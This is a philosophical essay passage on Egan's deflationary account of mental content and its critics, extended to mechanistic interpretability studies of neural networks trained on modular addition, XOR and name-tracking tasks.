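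She also argues that content explains nothing further on Shea's account, since correlations between internal states and the environment already explain why the frog succeeds. Shea answers that correlations can explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome, but not why the outcome counts as a success. In a tank full of lead pellets, a frog might swallow pellets as reliably as it once swallowed flies, but only swallowing flies counts as a success, because it kept the frog's ancestors alive.

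But Egan can mention that difference too, without saying that anything in the frog represents a fly. Shea therefore gives a good account of how success can be independent of our interests, but he does not show that we need content to explain that success.

### Treating something as a ball

In *Representationalism Defended*, Mohan Matthen bases an argument for content on how people respond to what they see. He considers a picture that looks like a photograph of a sphere but could be a lighting effect. A real sphere and the effect produce the same result, which he calls C, in the visual system. People cup their hands when they reach for something that produces C, and they expect it to roll if they see it on a slope.

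Matthen thinks these responses show that the visual system takes the object to be a sphere. If children in the Arctic, on the prairie and in the rainforest all came to respond this way without much exposure to spheres, we might conclude that the response is innate. The content "sphere" would then have a basis in the visual system, regardless of a theorist's interests.

Matthen's best evidence is the expectation that the object will roll. People learn that spheres roll, not that things producing C roll, and they can tell by touch whether something is a sphere or merely looks like one. A theory that mentions only C and its usual causes can explain why the expectation is often correct. Matthen thinks we also have to explain why someone has the expectation, and that she has it because she took the object to be a sphere.

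Matthen published his comments as "No Explanation without Representation". Egan (2013), in *Explaining representation*, replies that some computational models posit no representations. Her example is cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. She accepts that perceptual experience represents the world, but denies that the unconscious states that produce it must therefore have their content essentially.

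Her first point refutes the title taken literally, but does not explain why anyone expects a ball to roll. She could say that C causes the same further state that touching a sphere does, and that this state causes the expectation. That would explain any single response, but Matthen can reply that "sphere" identifies what the cupped hands, the expectation and the evidence of touch have in common.

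His test gives a less precise answer for the frog, which does little more than snap at something and swallow it. This behavior suggests that the frog treats the thing as food, but it would treat a fly as food in the same way.

### Finding the vehicles

Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that Egan cannot be both a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. They point out that researchers often change their minds about which neural activity is the vehicle. Researchers may begin by counting a cell's impulses and later decide that the timing matters, or move from single cells to a whole population. When they do, they also revise what they think the activity represents and what function it helps to compute.

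Suppose a cell fires four times in a tenth of a second whether an animal sees a vertical line or a horizontal one. Researchers who only count impulses will find no difference. But if the impulses come in a burst for vertical lines and at even intervals for horizontal ones, researchers may decide that the timing carries the information. They would not have looked for this pattern unless they had suspected that the cell had something to do with orientation. Mace and Roskies conclude that Egan's position is unstable, and that she should be either a pragmatist about both vehicles and content or a realist about both.

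Egan replies that a provisional attribution of content can help scientists discover a vehicle without being essential to that vehicle. She is right about the burst, which would occur whether or not anyone looked for it. But the brain contains many real patterns. If the number of impulses varied with the line's brightness and their timing varied with its orientation, researchers would treat the number as the vehicle when studying brightness and the timing as the vehicle when studying orientation. Egan's realism is compatible with this if she claims only that both patterns exist, not that one of them is the vehicle regardless of what we want to explain.

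In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) defends the explanatory role of content. He describes Egan's gloss as a way to market one's research, and says only pragmatic principles apply to it. This makes her view sound more permissive than it is. Egan expects scientists to revise a gloss as they learn what a cell responds to, so the evidence constrains the gloss even if it does not determine it completely.

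She also separates theory from gloss because theorists want their theories to apply even in environments where a particular gloss would be useless. This reason does not depend on neuroscience.

### Causes and reasons

Mazviita Chirimuuta agrees with much of what Egan says about science but objects to what Egan infers from it. *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* uses the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between causes, which we deal with when we explain why a nerve fired, and reasons, which we deal with when we ask whether someone's belief is true or justified.

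In her book, Egan says that a computational theory shows how an organism's activity is directed at things in its surroundings, as the frog's tongue is directed at the fly. This causal account does not yet specify what would make a state correct. The gloss adds that specification, and Egan calls the result a reconstruction of intentionality (the philosophical term for aboutness). She also writes that if science can explain our cognitive capacities, notions such as representation and content "will eventually drop out of the account".

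Chirimuuta replies that this would not be a discovery about content, because if scientific explanations may mention only causes, they exclude content from the start. Similarly, searching a field with a metal detector cannot show whether it contains wood.

In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that we do not have to choose between science and our ordinary picture of ourselves. She rejects two philosophical ideas that she thinks mix them up. One is that a theory of our cognitive capacities has to describe them in terms of content, and the other is that everyday talk about beliefs is an early form of cognitive science. In everyday life, she says, we attribute beliefs to people both to predict what they will do and to judge whether they are rational.

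Egan's and Chirimuuta's views are compatible on the main point. Egan can leave content out of computational theories without denying that people have beliefs about the world. Chirimuuta can accept this omission without agreeing that beliefs are less real than nerves.

### Standing for a number

Mathematical content raises a different problem, because numbers cannot cause anything, whereas a fly can affect a frog's nerves by reflecting light into its eye. Egan therefore thought that the usual naturalistic theories of content, which appeal to causes or evolutionary functions, could not explain how a neural state represents a number.

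Matthen doubts that there is a serious problem. He describes a cell in the retina that fires faster when light falls on the centre of the area it responds to, and more slowly when light falls on the surrounding ring. If the whole area is evenly lit, the two effects cancel out. When a boundary with darkness on its left and light on its right lies just to the left of the centre, the centre is lit and part of the ring is dark, so the cell fires faster than usual. When the boundary lies just to the right of the centre, the cell fires more slowly than usual. Matthen assigns these two cases the values 1 and −1, and every other case 0.

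Experimenters can check whether a cell behaves this way, and natural selection may have preserved such cells because they do. This explains why the cell has three kinds of response, but not why one of them represents the number −1, since "left", "neither" and "right" would describe the cell just as well.

Facchin argues that mathematical content cannot be both determinate and natural. We could interpret a device that adds two numbers from 1 to 9 as also working on American presidents, numbered in order of office. When it adds 7 and 9 to get 16, it also takes Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. The inverter raises a further difficulty because it computes NOT regardless of which state we call true. We can therefore know exactly which logical function it computes without knowing which state represents truth.

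Facchin also finds Egan's account circular. Egan seems to say that a device computes addition because its states represent numbers, and that its states represent numbers because we can interpret the device as adding.

Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, avoids the circle by starting with computation. On her account, a system adds if its physical states cause one another in a pattern that we can map to addition. It is then a "trivial consequence" that those states represent numbers, and in her precis she says there is little point in asking whether they really do. The mathematical description is justified if it captures the causal organisation that produces the capacity.

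This makes mathematical content look like a gloss too. Egan says it has a "pragmatic rationale, as does all content attribution", which is hard to reconcile with the straightforward realism about mathematical content she recommended in 2018. Shagrir has suggested that computation itself may be partly a gloss if content helps determine what a system computes, but the conclusion about mathematical content follows from Egan's own third claim.

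She can still distinguish the numbers from the causal pattern they describe. According to Orlandi, her book compares mathematical content to measurement. An object's mass can be given as 7 grams or 0.007 kilograms. The mass is the same either way, and the object has no special relation to the number 7. Similarly, the causal pattern in an adding device does not depend on our interests, and we can test for it by entering 53 and 47 and checking whether the output is the state we have paired with 100. Which states we pair with which numbers is a matter of convention.

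Orlandi wonders why we should call this content at all, since an object that weighs seven grams does not represent the number 7. The objection seems right. Egan's mathematical descriptions differ from her descriptions of flies and edges in that the causal pattern stays the same when the device moves to a new environment. That is a good reason to include the pattern in the theory, but we can do so without saying that the states represent numbers.

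### Errors that several networks share

Facchin's second argument, which would apply even if mathematical content were perfectly objective, concerns artificial neural networks that classify pictures. Such a network takes a list of numbers for the picture and gives a probability for each possible label. Engineers build it to do this, so nobody has to discover which function it computes.

Researchers can sometimes change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-classifying network confidently mislabels it. In some cases, changing one pixel is enough. Other networks often mislabel the same altered picture in the same way, although the numbers inside them are different. Facchin argues that if networks with different mathematical contents make the same error, those contents cannot explain it.

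He thinks that researchers explain such errors in terms of what the networks represent. Zhou and Firestone showed people altered pictures and asked them to guess which label a machine would choose. They guessed correctly well above chance. The researchers suggested that the networks do not distinguish between looking like a thing and appearing to be that thing. A plush toy, for instance, may look like a tiger without appearing to be one. Ilyas and colleagues said the errors occur because networks rely on features that usually indicate the correct label but are easily disrupted by small changes to the picture.

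Facchin moves too quickly from the numbers inside the networks to the functions they compute. Two networks can have different internal numbers and still give similar outputs for most pictures, so the mathematical contents of their inputs and outputs may largely agree. Ilyas and colleagues also define their features mathematically. Facchin replies that the definition is meant to capture properties of things in the world and depends on human judgement about which pictures are similar.

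He is right that we need more than the function to say that a network has made a mistake. Given the altered picture, the network produces exactly the output that its function assigns to that input. The output is wrong only because the picture shows, say, a cat. Egan would treat this like the case of the person who reaches for a cup and misses because of distorting glasses. She has always accepted that we have to mention cats to state the network's task.

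### Whether anything literally computes

In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Michael Kirchhoff disputes the part of Egan's view that she takes to be most secure, arguing that computational models are not literally true of the brain. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* applies this argument to Marr's formula for the retina, ∇²G ∗ I. The formula treats the light as perfectly smooth and free of noise, and applies the filter with infinite precision over an infinite area, which no group of nerve cells can do.

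Kirchhoff compares the formula to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive by assuming that the molecules of a gas do not interact. The law is useful, but nobody concludes from it that real molecules do not interact. He thinks we should be equally reluctant to conclude that the retina computes Marr's function.

Egan replies that a model can be idealised and still approximately true, and that scientists can revise it in light of evidence about behaviour and neural circuits. Matthen had earlier objected that neural networks are too "jittery" to compute exact functions, and she answered that pocket calculators are noisy too. If no neural structure can compute a proposed function even approximately, Egan says, the model is wrong.

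The infinite area is the easiest of Kirchhoff's idealisations to deal with. At 5σ from the centre of Marr's filter, the weight is less than one twenty-thousandth of its size at the centre. A filter that stopped there would give almost the same results for any ordinary image, so it would literally compute Marr's function to within a small error.

Egan also thinks that Kirchhoff's argument would prove too much, since it would imply that laptops do not literally compute either. Corey Maley makes a similar objection in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff denies that his view commits him to saying that no physical system computes anything, but he says that a computer cannot compute Marr's function "in the mathematical sense".

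In the comments on Kirchhoff's reply to Egan, the two discuss a calculator that adds 53 and 47. Kirchhoff objects that if it adds only under an interpretation, we have not shown that it really adds. Egan asks what more adding could be than having a causal organisation that we can interpret as adding. "We can't somehow force the mathematics into the world", she writes. Kirchhoff answers that it must also be *true* that the system computes that specific function.

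Egan is right that Kirchhoff does not say what the extra ingredient would be. But Kirchhoff's demand for a specific function is harder for Egan to meet once she accepts approximate truth. Subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one gives a filter very similar to Marr's, apart from its sign. Noisy recordings from the retina might fit both formulas equally well. Such recordings could show that the cells compute something close to Marr's function, but not that his formula describes the cells better than the other one does.

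## What a trained neural network computes

Neuroscientists have to infer from partial recordings what a retina computes, but anyone who has an artificial neural network's file can read every number in the network. Such a network passes signals through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and sends on a signal that depends on the total. During training, a program changes the weights until the outputs are mostly right. From then on, the weights determine the output for every possible input.

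But a list of a hundred thousand weights explains very little. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, look for a simpler function that the weights carry out, or for something that the internal states represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that these researchers can record and change almost any state of a network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Marr and many others argued that even such access to a brain would leave us far from understanding it.

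### Adding on a circle

Much of this research uses modular addition. Modulo 12, for example, 8 + 6 = 2, as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

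The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon gave the right answer for all of these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a clock face, each hour spans 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, the position of 2.

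The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles. If w is the angle covered by one step, it uses the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network separates right and wrong answers more clearly by using five circles, on which neighbours are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times that angle apart. If the five scores are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the number just above it gets about −2.

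A formula built from these five frequencies accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed the others instead, it improved slightly. These interventions show that the network depends on the five frequencies, whereas the formula's close fit alone might reflect a clever choice of formula.

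*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as representing numbers as rotations and combining the rotations. In Egan's terms, this description assigns mathematical content to the network's states.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and reported that many similar networks use another method, the "Pizza". A Pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles.

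On the clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is at 30 degrees, on the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line, so the line identifies the sum. But 10 and 4, which also add up to 2, are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock. Since the lines for all the sums pass through the centre, this midpoint doesn't identify the sum.

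The two methods thus compute different intermediate functions to reach the same answer. Researchers can test which one a network uses by checking whether the strength of the signal depends on how far apart the two numbers are, as it does in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied this question by treating all the units that share a frequency as a group. The midpoints of pairs of points on a circle fill a disc, whereas the Clock's summed angles would lie on its rim. In networks that were supposed to use the Clock, including one released by the Clock and Pizza researchers, the signals reaching the first layer of units after the numbers are combined formed a disc, and two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the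 Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

Their finding challenges the earlier account of how the network combines the two numbers, but not the account of the final scores, which can take the form cos w(a + b − c) whichever method produces them.

A third description is more abstract. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare what these networks do to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us replace one large modular sum with several small ones. For example, to add 8 and 11 modulo 15, we can find the sum's remainders when divided by 3 and by 5, which are 1 and 4. The answer is 4, the only number below 15 with both remainders.

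Since 113 is prime, it cannot be split exactly in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that each unit instead responds to a set of numbers that are close together on its own circle, and that the sets for different frequencies overlap only at the right answer. They regard the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out this strategy, so their description is compatible with both and leaves out the details on which the two differ.

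### One wave with two names

Sometimes two mathematical descriptions are equivalent, so that no experiment could choose between them. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, a paper on modular addition, measures how much of a network's activity depends only on the sum of its inputs. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) notes that we can build all such activity either from waves or from detectors that each respond to one particular sum. Modulo 3, a single wave and a single detector already have the same shape:

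| Sum modulo 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 120° times the sum | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Detector for a sum of 0, minus its average | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The wave is exactly one and a half times the detector, so if a unit's activity follows this pattern, we can say either that it computes a cosine or that it signals a sum of 0.

This is easily compatible with Egan's reading, because two formulas for the same rule specify the same function. The choice matters more to someone who wants to say what the unit is about, since an angle and the number 0 are different things.

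We can describe the activity of Nanda's network, which works with 113 numbers, using only ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Describing the same activity with detectors would take 113 of them, one for each sum. The wave description is shorter because the network's weights are concentrated on a few frequencies. This is a good reason to prefer it, though it does not make the longer description false.

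The relabelling that turned addition modulo 4 into multiplication modulo 5 also works for trained networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that multiplication modulo 113 has the same wave structure as addition, because the 112 non-zero numbers form a cycle under multiplication. A network that adds modulo 112 would multiply modulo 113 if we relabelled its inputs and outputs suitably. In practice, engineers prevent this ambiguity by deciding in advance which symbol stands for which number, but they don't decide what the network's internal states stand for.

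### Eighty-five circuits in one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many descriptions of these in-between states can fit a single network. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two layers of three units each between its inputs and its output, so they could search it exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is deleted, and found 85 that did so without error. They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, accepting any interpretation consistent with how the units responded. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, about 45,500 in all. Swapping 0 and 1 did not count as a new interpretation, so relabelling true and false does not explain this variety.

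Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. We can build XOR from simpler gates in many ways, for example as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". They tested two algorithms, looking for groups of units that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps when the researchers changed the units' states. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

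As the network's layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

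The network computes XOR under all these descriptions, but they differ on which functions its parts compute. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself may not be the one the whole network uses, and a stricter test might eliminate many of the 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. They also consider whether we need a unique explanation, since several may be equally good for predicting and controlling what a network does.

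### Matching a network to any algorithm

Researchers often test whether a network follows an algorithm by transferring a state from one run of the network to another. Suppose a network receives two pairs of symbols and must output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. Given AA and BC, it should output "no" because only the first pair matches. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results.

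To test this, we run the network on a different input whose first pair does not match, copy the state that should carry this result, and insert it into the original run. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now answer yes, because it will treat both pairs as mismatched. When such transfers always have the predicted effects, we call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

But to find the right state, we first need a map from the activity of the units to the steps of the algorithm. The simplest map assigns each step to its own units. A linear map can spread a step over many units, as a direction in the space of their combined activity. Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network followed the matching algorithm only when researchers allowed such a linear map.

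Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the map can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and every layer must have states that can produce every output. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

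Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. With a complicated map, an untrained network passed over 80 per cent of the transfer tests for matching pairs. They also tested language models on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then say that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to supply the name "Juana". Language models with random weights passed the transfer tests perfectly, although they had learned nothing about names or giving.

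The success must therefore have come largely from the map. Egan's requirement that an interpretation be fairly direct suggests the problem is that a powerful enough map can perform much of the computation we credit to the network, just as the brick wall "adds" only if we do the adding ourselves. But the requirement does not specify how much of the computation a map may perform.

One answer is to limit researchers to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that the results from these maps followed the language model's real ability more closely as it learned. But networks may store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Their title refers to this dilemma. They say they are inclined to favour linear maps here but cannot formally justify doing so.

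A better test may be whether the map works for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it mostly failed. Geiger and colleagues make such tests central to their account. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any map makes the transfers work, but they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. A good explanation should help us predict what the network will do in cases we have not examined. For example, if a network that compares shapes really checks whether each pair matches, it should also be able to compare arrows once it can tell up from down.

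This lets us choose between mathematical descriptions that fit equally well so far. However, Geiger and colleagues add that what counts as a good explanation depends on our goals and what we already know.

### Tests for a representation

In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property in the context of a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

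Geiger and colleagues apply these conditions to a version of the matching task in which the second pair consists of two faces. One step in the algorithm records whether the faces have the same expression. Its value varies with whether they do, and the final answer depends on it. If we set the value to "different" when both faces are smiling, the value is wrong, and the answer will usually be wrong too. The step therefore meets all three conditions.

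It is harder to say when a trained network misrepresents something. Suppose it treats one pair of mismatched faces as a match. We can say either that it follows the simple algorithm and misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly follows a slightly different algorithm, which checks whether the faces match *or* are that pair. The second description has the same fault as Segal's "crackdow", because it removes the error by widening the content. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple algorithm may explain more even though it is less accurate. They recognise that misrepresentation then seems to depend on our prioritising some descriptions over others, which brings them close to Egan's view of cognitive content.

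*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions make representation depend on the task, so what we learn from one task may not apply to another. It also rejects her condition about misrepresentation, partly because a system can succeed reliably with a mostly inaccurate representation. That is a good reason not to equate misrepresentation with failure, and Burge's overactive predator detector is another. But a mostly inaccurate representation still misrepresents, so such a system does not show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it.

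Another difficulty is that the vehicle may not be a physical part of the system. A circuit might check whether the first pair matches and then work out the final answer in one step. Nothing in it is devoted to the second pair, but we can deduce whether that pair matches from the other two results, so under a suitable map the circuit implements the original algorithm. Geiger and colleagues say we would then have to identify the vehicle by the changes to the circuit that put it into the right condition. Egan's realism about vehicles is less straightforward if a vehicle can be this abstract.

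These tests do not show whether the mathematical reading or the content reading is correct, because Geiger and colleagues assume from the start that the inputs represent faces. If we assume instead that the inputs are just numbers, the same state still passes the tests, but it then counts as representing whether two numbers are equal.

### Names for internal features

Researchers often name the internal states of language models after concepts such as "truthfulness" or "positive sentiment". A common method is to find a direction in the model's activity that varies with the concept and push the activity along it to see how the output changes. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists several assumptions behind this practice, including that a concept has a single direction, stays the same in every context and belongs to one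 layer. It warns that a feature may not have a single representation.

We can mislabel a direction even if it has reliable effects. In the sentences about Juana and Kristi, Sutter and colleagues looked for a state that records the order in which the names appear. We could label this state "which name occurs twice" or "who is acting", because the person whose name occurs twice is always the one who gives or says something. If changing the state makes the model answer "Kristi" instead of "Juana", that result supports both labels equally.

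To test whether the state tracks the giver or the repeated name, one could use a sentence in which Kristi's name still occurs twice but she *receives* something from Juana. If the state stays the same, it tracks the repeated name, and "giver" was the wrong label. An intervention can show that a state affects the network's output, but we need contrasts like this one to find out what it tracks.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model that learned modular addition with pictures in place of numbers. Diffusion models produce pictures by gradually removing noise. The paper reports that this model encodes the pictures as waves and combines them using the same trigonometric identities that Nanda and colleagues described. As evidence, it shows that the identities account well for the activity along the internal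 directions that help to produce each picture.

This fit shows that the activity has the form that modular addition would give it, but not what would change if someone removed a wave. Testing that requires an intervention, such as the ablations Nanda and colleagues performed on their own network.

The claim that the model adds *numbers* also depends on how we label the pictures. In the simplest version of the task, each number has exactly one picture, so the training examples amount to a table of which picture goes with which pair. We could replace the pictures one for one with photographs of different animals without changing the pattern in the table. The waves show that the model has found this pattern, but not that it represents the pictures as numbers.

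### What the readings imply

Facchin applies his view to trained image classifiers, and Geiger and colleagues also apply theirs to trained networks. Burge, Egan and Shagrir developed their positions mainly for minds and brains, so applying those positions to trained networks is an extrapolation.

Modular addition is a poor test of the content reading because the task is already about numbers, so the mathematical content of the network's outputs is also their content in the task's domain. The two would differ if one copy of a network that adds modulo 12 worked out the time in a railway office and another worked out musical notes, of which there are twelve in an octave. Egan would treat the copies as computational duplicates, like the adding boxes in the shop and the warehouse.

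Burge would say that the computations differ if the two networks really represent hours and notes. But he might well deny that they represent anything, since each receives only symbols that people have agreed to use in a certain way. An image classifier is a better candidate for content, because its pictures record light from real objects. Even so, Burge would ask whether it has anything like perceptual constancy or only registers patterns in the picture.

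Shagrir would agree with Egan about the railway office and the musician, because hours and notes stand in the same formal relations. The XOR network is more of a challenge for him. It supports his premise that one system can implement many structures at once, but it is hard to see how we could use content to choose among them. The inputs and the output represent the same things whichever of the 85 circuits we consider, and every circuit is sufficient for the task. Content could rule out some of the circuits only if the units between the inputs and the output already had contents of their own.

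The same result counts against Egan's reply about the gate and the two arms, that nothing is indeterminate once we specify how the gate behaves. Méloux and colleagues knew everything about how their network behaved and still found thousands of descriptions of its parts. Egan could restrict her claim to the function of the whole network, but Marr's formula for the retina describes a part of a larger system. She could also accept several descriptions of a part as equally true, in which case a computational theory would specify *a* function that the part computes rather than *the* function.

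### Training as an answer to "why"

Engineers seem to supply the why element for trained networks, since they choose both the training data and the objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. Nanda's network was trained to give the right sum, so it is clear why addition suits the objective.

But early in training the same network got every training pair right without having learned to add, because it had memorised them. Memorising and adding fit the training data equally well. The training method also included a steady pressure to keep the weights small, which helps explain why the network ended up adding. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking did not occur without some pressure of this kind. Adding is the better method because the other 70 per cent of the pairs follow the same rule. This fact about the task as a whole plays the same part in the explanation as Marr's fact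 that surfaces are mostly smooth.

Explaining how a function arose is therefore different from showing that it suits a task. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes networks trained on every possible pair. In one example with 15 numbers and 1,024 units, each unit still settled on a single frequency, and success with unseen pairs cannot be the reason because there were none. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves to training itself, through a "lottery ticket mechanism" that operates when training starts from random weights. To show that the waves suit the task, we would also have to know what they are good for.

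McCracken and colleagues provide part of that answer. They treat each possible answer's score as a sum of waves with equal amplitudes and random frequencies, and prove an upper limit on how many frequencies are needed. For 113 numbers, their formula implies that four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer's score will exceed every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. With ten thousand times as many numbers, twelve frequencies would be enough. A network can therefore separate a huge number of possible answers with only a few waves.

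This explanation of why a few frequencies are enough is about efficiency, like Marr and Hildreth's reasons for choosing the Gaussian blur. Shagrir's idea of resemblance adds an explanation of why circles are useful, because turning through one angle and then another has the same mathematical form as adding two numbers modulo 113.

When a network deals with the world outside mathematics, its training data cover only a sample of the situations in which people will use it. Suppose a language model learns to complete sentences like the one about Kristi by choosing whichever name has occurred only once. This method works perfectly for those sentences. But if the story continues with a question about who has the mango after Kristi gave it to Juana, both names have occurred twice, and the method gives no answer.
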